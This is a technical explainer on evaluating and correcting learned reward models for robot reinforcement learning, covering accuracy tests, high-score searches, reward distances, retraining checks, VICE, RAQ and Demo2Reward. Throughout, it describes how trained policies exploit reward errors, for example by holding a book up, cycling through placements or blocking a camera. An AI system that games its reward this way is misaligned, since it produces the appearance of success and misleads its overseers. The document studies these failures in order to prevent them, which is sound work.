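Accuracy is useful for rejecting bad rewards. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy on new videos correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained with that model. But the models compared were all of one kind, taken from different stages of training, including before they had learned the task, so they varied widely in quality. A high correlation over such a range does not mean that accuracy can be used to pick the better of two good models.

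In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models for text on data with different shares of randomly reversed labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 when the reward only picked the best of several finished answers, and 0.64 when a policy trained on the reward. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

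Wen and colleagues found that testing reward models on answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently make accuracy a better guide. This seems to conflict with the advice to test on the starting policy's rollouts, and with Razin and colleagues' finding that rewards accurate only on other models' outputs trained policies poorly. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues created differences between rewards by reversing labels at random. Such errors are less likely to be concentrated on one policy's behaviour than the errors of a classifier that fails to tell two drawers apart.

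A large variance also helps less when the reward is inaccurate. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every starting policy. But that model was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise accordingly. They also found that accurate rewards usually reach a given level of true reward with less change to the policy, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward.

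Accuracy is much closer to the right measure when no policy trains on the classifier's scores. The classifier's errors still matter, but the robot does not learn to produce the failures that the classifier misses. In *Robometer*, the reward model also served as a failure detector for 100 runs of a real robot and did better on average than four alternatives.

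## Testing a reward beyond a labelled test set

A labelled test set and the check on the starting policy's rollouts cover only behaviour already recorded. To test the reward further, an engineer can search for behaviour that it scores too highly, compare runs that differ in one important condition, measure how far the reward is from a reference reward, or train a fresh policy on the reward and see what the policy does.

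### Searching for high-scoring failures

A search can look for false positives before training, with a person checking what it finds. Reddy and colleagues call their version ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It first uses recordings of random behaviour to train a model of the environment, which predicts what would happen without running the robot. It then repeats three steps:

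1. Construct a trajectory that the current reward scores as highly as possible.
2. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Retrain the reward with the new labels.

The first step maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where τ is the trajectory, J is its total predicted reward and p is its probability under the model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic. With λ = 0, the search can jump to states that the robot could not reach in one step. ReQueST also constructs three other kinds of trajectory: ones that several reward networks disagree about, ones with the lowest predicted reward, and ones unlike anything labelled so far.

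In the navigation experiment, a point had to move to a goal region and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. A few demonstrations showed neutral states in the lower left and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The first high-scoring trajectories led well past the goal to the upper right corner, because the reward extrapolated from the demonstrations and kept rising in that direction. Labelling those states as neutral corrected the error before any policy could exploit it.

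Reddy and colleagues measured how exploitable a reward was by its false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that it classified as good. ReQueST made these errors rare. Its reward also identified every unsafe state, and the agent that used it never entered the trap. Two baselines used labels only on real behaviour in the training environment. Their rewards identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

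The comparison was one-sided by design, since the baselines hardly ever encountered the trap. When the agent was tested from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. The search was also unusually easy. Each trajectory was a single jump to any point in a square, and a simulated user with access to the true reward supplied the labels. Leaving out the trajectories that the networks disagreed about hurt performance in this task, but leaving out the reward-maximising ones did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence for labelling constructed behaviour in general than for searching for high scores.

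Searching for high scores has a clear advantage as a test, because one confirmed false positive is enough to show that the reward needs work. Finding none is only weak evidence that the reward is sound, since the search may have stopped at a local maximum or the model may be unable to represent the exploit. For example, a model trained on random arm movements has seen few successful grasps, so it would be a poor guide to what happens when a gripper holds a book badly. The person also has to recognise the failure. In a car-racing game with image observations, unrealistic trajectories were hard to interpret, and ReQueST worked best when it kept to realistic ones.

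The most demanding requirement is a model of the environment. A simpler version needs only rollouts from several policies. An engineer sorts them by learned reward and watches them, starting with the highest-scoring. In Luo and colleagues' second drawer experiment, this would have exposed the problem at once, since most of the highest-scoring runs opened the wrong drawer.

### Pairs of runs that differ in one condition

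A contrast test checks a specific suspicion. It pairs a run that deserves credit with one that looks similar but does not, so that a reward based on the similarity gives itself away. Liang and colleagues built such a test, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are ones that policies really make. The videos form four groups:

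| What varies | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the motion has an effect | Wiping with an empty gripper | Score the real effect higher |
| Whether the run obeys the instruction | Placing an object at the wrong destination | Score the correct placement higher |
| Whether an achievement lasts | Knocking over a shelf after filling it | Lower the score at the loss |
| Whether the camera shows the result | A view that hides the deciding detail | Report that the evidence is insufficient |

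Annotators wrote down which conditions earn credit in each task and when that credit lapses, then marked each gain and loss frame by frame in every run. These marks give a reference curve of how much of the task is done at each moment, which falls at least once in more than half of the runs. The test checks only whether a model's scores move in the right direction or come in the right order, so it can compare models that use different scales.

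Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose vision-language models. The best evaluators gave the highest end-of-run score in a task to the most complete run at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would pick that run less than half the time.

Scores during a run were much less reliable. The next table shows how six of the evaluators handled falls in the reference curve. The last two columns, which both have a maximum of 1, show how closely scores followed elapsed time in successful runs and how well final scores ranked the runs of a task.

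| Evaluator | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real | Correlation with time | Ranking of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 49% | 15% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 27% | 28% | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 47% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 24% | 74% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
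| Elapsed time, ignoring the video | 0% | none reported | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last row shows why a common test of progress rewards is misleading. Researchers often check whether scores rise steadily during successful demonstrations, but a reward that only tracked elapsed time would pass perfectly. RoboReward does well on this test but detects almost no drops in progress, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

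About nine in ten changes in the reference curve are rises, so an evaluator that always reports a rise has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, an average of about 0.47. Half of the specialised models scored lower than this average when given one camera view.

Missed falls in progress matter a great deal for a dense reward, which the policy receives throughout a run instead of only at the end. Suppose a model compares two frames and gives +1 when it reports a rise in progress and −1 when it reports a fall. Given pairs of frames, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 92% of real rises and about 36% of real falls. If a robot repeatedly puts a book on a shelf and takes it off, and the model makes errors at these average rates, each placement adds at least 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 to the expected reward and each removal subtracts at most 0.36. The robot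 gains about 0.5 or more per cycle without making any progress, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again.

Giving each frame its own score and rewarding changes in that score prevents this loop, because the changes cancel over a cycle. This does not help if the score stays high after the book has fallen and stays down. In the run where the robot knocked over a shelf, the scores from five of nine evaluators fell, while the scores from two, including VLAC-Cut, ended higher than before the accident.

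When a run suffered a setback, general-purpose models responded much more often to a dropped object than to a wrong destination, which looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Robometer was among the best at detecting wrong destinations, but it still missed at least half of them. It rarely gave failed runs in the first two groups a final score typical of a completed run. Yet in *CriticHack* it could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one, so a good average over many tasks does not show that a reward is reliable for a particular task.

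Hiding the camera view needed to judge the task made nearly every evaluator less accurate, and none had a way to report that it could not judge. When the view showed nothing relevant to the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress. A policy that can block a camera, as in Xu and Denil's stacking task, could exploit this weakness. Extra cameras helped models with separate inputs for each view, including SOLE-R1.

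Liang and colleagues conclude that current models are good enough to select and filter whole runs, but that none is good enough to serve as a dense reward. Their results directly support the first conclusion. The second is plausible, but they did not train any policies, so it is unclear how low a score on this test has to be before training fails. SOLE-R1 has been used to train policies successfully on several tasks, despite its many false alarms on this test.

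Labelling is most of the work, since somebody has to judge every moment of each run. For one task, a much smaller set may be enough. An engineer who trains the bookshelf robot could record ten runs in which the book stays on the shelf and ten in which it falls off again, with the same camera and similar movements. This set can miss biases in the reward, because each pair of runs tests only a difference that somebody thought of, and no policy has searched for others.

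### Distance from a reference reward

If the true reward is known, comparing its raw values with those of the learned reward can mislead, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the values without changing the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance between rewards that ignores such changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

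EPIC first converts each reward R to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the reward for every move out of a state, it also raises that state's average, and the subtraction cancels the two. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

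distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose, for example, that a book is either on the table or on the shelf, the discount γ is 0.5, and all four transitions are equally common. The true reward is 1 when the book ends a step on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Reward A is the true reward plus shaping, with Φ = 2 for the shelf and 0 for the table. Reward B is 1 for each move from table to shelf and 0 otherwise.

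| Transition | True reward | A | B | Canonical form of true reward and A | Canonical form of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Table to shelf | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Shelf to table | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Shelf to shelf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

A's average reward is 1 for moves from the table, −1 for moves from the shelf and 0 overall, so the canonical value in its second entry is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

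The EPIC distance between A and the true reward is 0, even though their raw values look quite different. B looks more like the true reward, but their canonical forms have a correlation of only 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53. B is a bad reward because, starting from the table, it gives a higher total for moving the book back and forth forever (1.33) than for shelving it and leaving it there (1).

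Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by being optimal for the learned reward instead. The loss is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and grows if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1, the largest possible loss is 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only for distances below 1/8, even with K = 1.

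EPIC also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists this among the changes that preserve the best policy, along with scaling and shaping. That is true if episodes never end, as the theory assumes. If episodes can end, EPIC can miss survival and termination bias unless the comparison includes an absorbing state with its own reward.

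For learned rewards there is a further problem, because the canonical form averages over all pairs of states, including impossible ones. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resembles this, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

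C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. Shaping still cancels, but nearly all the transitions are now realistic. The last term can still pair two states that do not follow each other, though they are usually close. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC did. But DARD needs a model of the environment, and its result may not hold if the environment changes.

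*STARC* (2023) proves that for EPIC and similar metrics, a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. For example, two rewards can disagree about every possible transition but share very large values on impossible ones. The shared values dominate the correlation, so the distance is close to 0 even though the best policies are opposites. EPIC's own bound still holds because the large values also increase ‖R‖, but this makes the bound too loose to be useful. STARC replaces EPIC and DARD with a more general family of metrics that have stronger guarantees.

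All three metrics need a reference reward, which is their main limitation. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and anyone who has one can usually train on it directly. The metrics are therefore most useful for developing a method in simulation, where researchers can compare many learned rewards with a known one and then use the best method elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping rewards learned in different ways and trusting the largest group. This is risky if the rewards share training data, since they may also share a spurious feature.

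### Ranking policies without a true reward

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, replace the reference reward with a series of policies whose order of quality is known. Their data consist of pairs of recorded runs from the same starting state, with one run in each pair preferred to the other. The test has four steps:

1. Clone the policy behind the rejected runs.
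2. Use the preferred runs to estimate how valuable each action is to the expert, and shift the cloned policy towards the more valuable actions in small steps. If the estimates are exact, each step improves the policy.
3. Run the resulting policies and total the learned reward for each.
4. Compare the order of these totals with the order of the policies.

The score is the average rank correlation between the two orders. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0.9 if they rank five policies and differ only by a swap of two neighbours. For a classifier reward, the demonstrations could serve as the preferred runs and failed rollouts from the starting policy as the rejected ones, if both begin in the same states.

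Wang and colleagues tested five rewards of known quality on a grid task, in which the agent fetches a key to open a door, and on HalfCheetah. The distance from STARC appears with its sign reversed, so that higher is better in every column:

| Reward | STARC, key and door | Policy ranking, key and door | STARC, HalfCheetah | Policy ranking, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
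| True reward with shaping | −1.32 | 0.98 | −0.67 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | −1.66 | 0.64 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | −1.73 | 0.48 | −0.81 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.60 | −0.94 | −1.89 | −0.93 |

The policy ranking ordered the rewards correctly in both tasks. STARC's version should have given the first two rows the same score but did not, which suggests that the theoretical guarantee can fail when such a distance is estimated from samples. A simpler test that only checks whether the preferred runs score higher gave a perfect 1 to all four informative rewards, including the one with a large irrelevant bonus.

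The last row is odd because a constant reward contains no information about quality. A positive constant would produce this result in the grid task because better policies finish sooner and collect the reward fewer times. The test would then be detecting survival bias, which EPIC can miss. This does not explain the result for the random reward in HalfCheetah, where a policy cannot end the episode early.

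Wang and colleagues trained no policies on the learned reward, and the same series of policies can test any number of rewards, so the method needs only modest computation. They warn that the ordering becomes unreliable if there are too few runs to estimate the expert's action values. They also describe a high test score as necessary for a good reward, and valid only for the behaviour that the data cover. All the policies in the series lie between the rejected behaviour and the expert's. If the learned reward is highest for a spinning arm and no policy in the series spins its arm, the test can still return a score of 1.

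### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

The most direct test lets a new policy look for the errors:

1. Freeze the learned reward.
2. Start a policy with random weights and train it on that reward alone.
3. Measure the true outcome.
4. Repeat with other random seeds, and if possible train a control policy on the true reward.

The control separates a bad reward from weak training. If the control fails too, the result says little about the reward.

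McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used this test on rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips. Each reward had trained alongside a first policy, which supplied new clips as it improved. Researchers usually judge such a reward by how well that first policy does.

In HalfCheetah, judging a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it was misleading. McKinney and colleagues varied how long this first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the first policy earned more true reward, but fresh policies trained on the frozen learned reward earned less. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each setting had 10 learned rewards and 5 fresh policies per reward. The researchers suggest that a strong first policy filled the data with good behaviour,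 leaving few examples of how to get from bad behaviour to good. The reward would then give little guidance to a fresh policy, which starts out behaving badly.

A second experiment shows how a reward can fail in a region that the first policy avoids. The agent had to stay inside one of two connected rooms. Since the first policy mostly stayed there, the data contained little about the other room, and the reward network sometimes gave that room spuriously high values. Some fresh policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. Averaging five networks removed these failures because the networks' errors outside the data partly cancelled. The first policies did equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the difference. Xu and Denil's experiments showed that ensembles do not always solve this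 problem.

The tasks were simple simulations with artificial preferences, and the effect did not appear in all of them. In a small grid world, longer training of the first policy did not harm the fresh ones, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew. The two tests can therefore disagree, because a reward may be wrong in places that do not affect what a policy learns.

McKinney and colleagues did not test discriminators, but there is good reason to expect the same problem with them. A policy trained with GAIL learns from a long series of discriminators, and only the last one remains. Suppose the bookshelf policy first waves its arm, then holds the book up in front of the shelf, and finally shelves it. The discriminator learns to give each mistake a low score while the policy is making it. Once the policy shelves the book, the recent rollouts contain neither mistake,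 so the loss no longer pushes their scores down, and the network may forget what it had learned about them.

The first policy is unaffected because it no longer makes those mistakes, but a fresh policy starts out making them. If the final discriminator gives 0.5 to shelving the book and 0.6 to holding it up, the fresh policy can settle on holding it up, and no new discriminator will correct it. Even a perfectly fitted final discriminator does not prevent this, because if the first policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 wherever they go and undefined everywhere else.

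Keeping old rollouts among the negatives should reduce the forgetting. Some methods also aim for a reusable reward. McKinney and colleagues cite one by Ni and colleagues, in which a reward learned from demonstrations trained fresh policies that performed as well as the expert. Failing the test matters if the reward will be used to train a larger network, a different robot or a policy with a better algorithm. It matters less if only the first policy is needed, because the reward can then be discarded.

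When a success classifier has been frozen from the start, retraining a policy against it is just another training run. Repeating the run is useful because a single run can miss an exploit, as with Li and colleagues' judge of math answers.

Retraining is the only one of these tests that optimizes a policy against the reward, as real use does, but it also takes the most resources. Every seed requires a full training run, and somebody has to measure the true outcome independently. On a physical robot, a policy that exploits the reward may break something, so the test is best run in a simulator if a good one exists.

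If a policy newly trained on a learned reward behaves well, the reward has passed the test only for the environment and training algorithm used. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Every new policy trained on this reward goes to A, so the reward passes. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy trained on the same reward goes to C, the state the user likes least.

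## Correcting the classifier while the policy trains

Tests before training can miss an exploit that the policy finds later, so researchers have to keep comparing the learned reward with true outcomes. Robohub's blog post *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved in a way that the classifier's training data did not cover, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. Anyone looking only at a plot of the learned reward would have thought the task was solved.

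### What to watch

An engineer can take three measurements at regular intervals:

- The average learned reward and the true success rate on the same random sample of recent rollouts. A person labels the sample without seeing the scores.
- The share of held-out demonstrations that the classifier accepts.
- The kinds of behaviour among the highest-scoring rollouts since the last check. A new kind deserves attention even if it is still rare.

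Adding the highest-scoring rollouts to the random sample would distort the success rate, so they have to be kept separate. Small samples can reliably detect only large changes in that rate. If success rises from 20% to 30% between two checks of 50 rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is 8.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 10-point increase.

| Learned reward | True success | Most likely cause |
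|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | The policy is exploiting false positives |
| Rises | Rises, but one kind of failure also becomes more common | The classifier rewards that failure too |
| Flat | Flat | The reward gives too little signal |
| Flat or falling, with a refitted classifier | Rises | The policy is getting harder to distinguish from the expert |

The first pattern can occur without an exploit if the reward is continuous, because the policy may be getting closer to the goal without reaching it yet. Watching the highest-scoring rollouts usually shows which is happening. The policy is making progress if its near misses improve from one check to the next, and is exploiting the classifier if every video shows the same odd pose.

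If a policy's success falls while the learned reward keeps rising, exploitation is the more likely cause. A fall in success alone is weaker evidence. When Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on the true reward in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, success still declined slightly after its peak, probably because the training algorithm was unstable.

The second pattern, which Robometer's reward produced in the drawer task, shows up only if the engineer counts each kind of failure separately.

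If both curves are flat, testing the classifier on held-out demonstrations helps find the cause. If it rejects them, it is probably rejecting the policy's successes too. If it accepts them, the policy is probably not reaching anything that earns a reward.

Refitting the classifier can change the score it gives the same rollout. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled rollouts with every new version separates changes in the classifier from changes in the policy. If acceptance of held-out demonstrations falls while acceptance of the training demonstrations stays high, the classifier is memorising, as GAIL's discriminator did in Xu and Denil's lifting task. A frozen classifier always gives the same recording the same score, so it is more useful to score a newly recorded demonstration now and then, since a low score may mean that the camera has moved.

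### Adding the policy's states as negatives

VICE (2018) was an early attempt to remove exploits during training. It repeatedly retrains the classifier, using a person's examples of the finished task as positives and the states the policy visits as negatives. *SERL* (Luo, Hu et al., 2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, explains that when the policy reaches a state the classifier wrongly scores as success, VICE adds that state to the negatives, and the next update lowers its score.

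The original version gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D = p / (p + π(a|s))

The discriminator is D = p / (p + π(a|s)), where p is the part the network learns and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The reward log D − log(1 − D) therefore equals log p − log π(a|s). When D reaches 0.5 everywhere, p equals π(a|s), so p still distinguishes the actions the policy prefers from the ones it avoids, but GAIL's discriminator no longer does.

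Fu and colleagues also compared VICE with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. VICE ended closer to the goal in crawling (0.64 against 1.61) and pushing (0.09 against 0.17), but not in the maze (0.20 against 0.11). The learned reward probably helped because it rises as the robot approaches the goal, even before it succeeds. The crawling result is uncertain because five runs with the true reward varied widely. VICE also needed many examples of success states, from 500 for crawling to 10,000 for pushing.

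### Why the batches have to be balanced

VICE labels every visited state as a failure, including the policy's real successes. The classifier will still output at least 0.5 for successful states if each training batch is half positive and half negative, according to Stanford's lecture slides *Reward Learning* (2025).

This follows from the formula for the optimal D. If we treat all finished states as one group that makes up a share q of the visited states, the group scores 1/(1 + q), which cannot fall below 0.5.

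Without balancing, the classifier gives finished states a low score because the visited states far outnumber the success examples. Suppose a person supplies 80 success examples and the policy visits 19,000 states, 10% of which are finished. With balanced batches, D for a finished state is 1/1.1 = 0.91. The raw data contain 80 positives and 1,900 finished states mislabelled as failures, so training on them directly gives D = 80/1,980 = 0.04.

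The guarantee applies to the group as a whole, not to each state in it. Suppose a bookshelf has two free slots, and 90% of the examples show the book in the left one. If the policy has learned to use only the right slot and every state it visits is a finished one, D is 0.1/(0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09 for the right slot and 1 for the left. The refitted reward then pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

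Early in training, a refitted classifier can also separate its data so well that it gives the policy almost no reward. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which takes its success examples from the last states of demonstrations, therefore relies on regularisation to limit how sharply the classifier can separate its data. According to the Stanford slides, the trained policy succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 26% for direct imitation of the same 50 demonstrations.

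The wrong regularisation can mislead the policy. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers in a simple maze. A fully trained classifier gave no useful signal between the start and the goal. Using weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) or stopping training early made the reward smoother but put peaks in the wrong places.

Their alternative fits the classifier twice for each state it scores, once with that state added as a success and once with it added as a failure. If p₁ is the first fit's probability of success and p₀ is the second fit's probability of failure, the reward is p₁/(p₁ + p₀). For a state that the policy has visited n times and that resembles no other, p₁ is 1/(n + 1) and p₀ is 1, so the reward is 1/(n + 2). An unvisited state earns 0.5, and after eight visits it earns 0.1. This draws the policy into new regions, but it is safe only if the classifier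 is continually refitted, because a frozen version would reward the policy for reaching any unfamiliar state.

Refitting the classifier also makes stored rewards out of date. Singh and colleagues therefore store states and actions without rewards and recompute the rewards for each update. *REBOOT* (2023) reuses a robot hand's experience with other objects. It found that a classifier for the new task would give almost all of that experience a negligible reward, so it scores each old recording with the classifier from the recording's own task.

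### Asking a person about the highest scores

In 2019, Singh and colleagues added a person to the loop. Their method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on an initial set of labelled states.
2. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps, with log D as the reward.
3. Show the user the state with the highest D since the last query, and ask whether it is a success.
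4. Add the labelled state to the data, update the classifier and return to step 2.

Active learning methods often request labels for the examples whose classification is most uncertain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly, because the aim is to find the false positives that the policy exploits, which are among the high-scoring states, rather than to classify every state correctly. Successes are also rarer than failures in most tasks, so a confirmed success is more useful for training the classifier than another failure.

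VICE-RAQ combines RAQ with VICE because RAQ alone learns from very few of the states that the robot visits. If the person answers "success", the state is added to the positive examples. A "failure" answer changes nothing, since VICE already uses every visited state as a negative. The person's answers in VICE-RAQ therefore supply new successes and offset some of the wrong labels that refitting creates, whereas in RAQ they can correct false positives.

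The robot experiments used camera images and 80 success examples per task. The labels in the table apply to RAQ and VICE-RAQ, and the last four columns give success rates over 10 trials:

| Task | Labels | Training time | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
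| Put a book in a free slot | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user labelled at most 0.4% of the states in any task. The fixed classifier failed on three tasks where VICE-RAQ succeeded, which is good evidence that correcting the classifier during training helped. The contrast between RAQ and VICE is less reliable, because ten trials of a trained policy don't measure how much results vary between training runs, and both methods varied a lot between runs in simulation.

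The classifier also needed smoothing, so Singh and colleagues trained it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. For example, a mix of 70% success image and 30% failure image had the label 0.7. This made the score change more gradually as the robot approached the goal.

### What current systems do

*SERL* still offered VICE alongside a fixed classifier in 2024, but recent robot systems often develop the reward before training and then freeze it. *PAKT*, from September 2026, gives a reward of 1 when its frozen classifier's success probability exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. A person still supervises the training but corrects the policy instead of the reward. When the robot acts unsafely or inefficiently, the operator holds down a button to pause the policy and guides the arm by hand. The corrected run goes into both the demonstrations and the policy's own experience,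 and the training algorithm samples equally from the two.

These interventions show the policy better behaviour but do not correct the classifier's errors. If the classifier rewards the robot for a badly seated memory module, the operator can demonstrate the correct insertion, but the classifier will still give the bad one a reward of 1. Constant supervision does make it likely that somebody will notice the error.

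### Rewriting the instruction with Demo2Reward

Demo2Reward (Gumbsch et al., June 2026) also makes its correction before training. It applies to vision-language models that judge success from a video and a written instruction, and it changes only the instruction.

The researchers first tested training without a correction. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, classified whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. Qwen3-VL-8B often classified the task as complete as soon as the robot picked up the nut.

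Demo2Reward then uses three demonstrations to improve the instruction in simulated tasks:

1. Cut each demonstration off after every time step. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, each with a label for whether the task is complete in its last frame.
2. Test the current instruction on all the clips.
3. Give a second vision-language model the instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the first model misjudged, and ask for a better instruction.
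4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips. Repeat this 100 times.

The score is

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes false positives count far more than false negatives. An instruction that rejects every clip scores 1.00, the same as one that accepts every finished clip and 1% of the unfinished ones. A search that reaches an instruction that rejects everything rarely moves on to a better one, so the researchers run ten searches and keep the best result.

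For the nut, the new instruction describes a grey circular object that must sit fully on a red peg with no visible gap. The table shows how the rewriting changed the model's judgements in four tasks:

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
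| Can in a container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The first row helps explain the failed run. With the original instruction, the model rejected 94.7% of the unfinished clips but an even larger share of the finished ones, so J (recall minus the false-positive rate) was negative.

In the last two rows, J fell from 74 to 69 points for the can and from 32 to 7 for the square nut, but policies trained with the new instructions did better in both tasks. One possible reason is that J is a good guide only if the errors are random, and a policy can learn to trigger a premature "finished" repeatedly. Another is that the model judged only the end of each episode in these experiments. By then the robot may have let go of the nut, which makes a success easier to recognise than in a clip that stops at the moment of completion.

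These percentages come from the clips that the search used to choose the instruction, so the error rate would probably be higher on new videos. The clips all come from successful demonstrations, so they include unfinished attempts but no dropped nuts or wrong objects.

Policy training is therefore the better test. In four simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Demo2Reward beat every other vision-language reward and raised success by up to 40%. In a task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it did nearly as well as the true reward. RoboReward produced no useful policy in these simulations, even after Gumbsch and colleagues tried different ways of scaling its scores. They suggest that RoboReward, which learned from videos of real robots, may not transfer to simulation.

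On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, training with Demo2Reward worked as well as training with a hand-written success check. After about 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The test was modest, with three runs, and the robot started with the lid in its gripper. The success check also measured only the gripper's position, not the lid.

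The rewriting can introduce spurious conditions. One instruction for closing a box requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, and the one for the mug requires a green dot near the machine's spout. Such conditions can work in the scene where the demonstrations took place but fail elsewhere. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change, and suggest adding demonstrations from several camera positions. Adding labelled failures from the starting policy would address a different gap by giving the search examples of mistakes that no expert makes.

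### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Error it addresses | New error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on the policy's states | False positives that the policy visits | Treats successes as failures, or leaves no signal |
| Ask a person about high scores | False positives near the top, or missing kinds of success | Misses lower-scoring failures and anything the image hides |
| Use the lowest score of an ensemble | Errors that differ between networks | Rejects unfamiliar successes |
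| Strengthen the KL penalty | Exploits far from the starting policy | Preserves the starting policy's own failures |
| Stop training early | Exploits that appear late | Stops before the policy has learned the task |
| Rewrite the instruction | A wrong idea of what counts as finished | Adds conditions that fit only the demonstrations |

An ensemble helps only if its members score the exploit differently. In Xu and Denil's lifting task, the ensemble did no better than a single model.

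A KL penalty leaves the reward's errors alone and limits how far the policy can move towards them. In the earlier bookshelf example, a real attempt earned an average of 0.56 and holding the book up in front of the shelf earned 0.95. If the policy can only choose between these two behaviours and starts with 1% of the second, the formula for training with a KL penalty gives its final share:

| β | Share of rollouts that hold the book up | True success rate |
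|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 2% |

The strongest KL penalty prevents the collapse, but the policy ends up no better than when it started. A KL penalty also helps little when training begins with random behaviour, because there is no good behaviour to stay close to.

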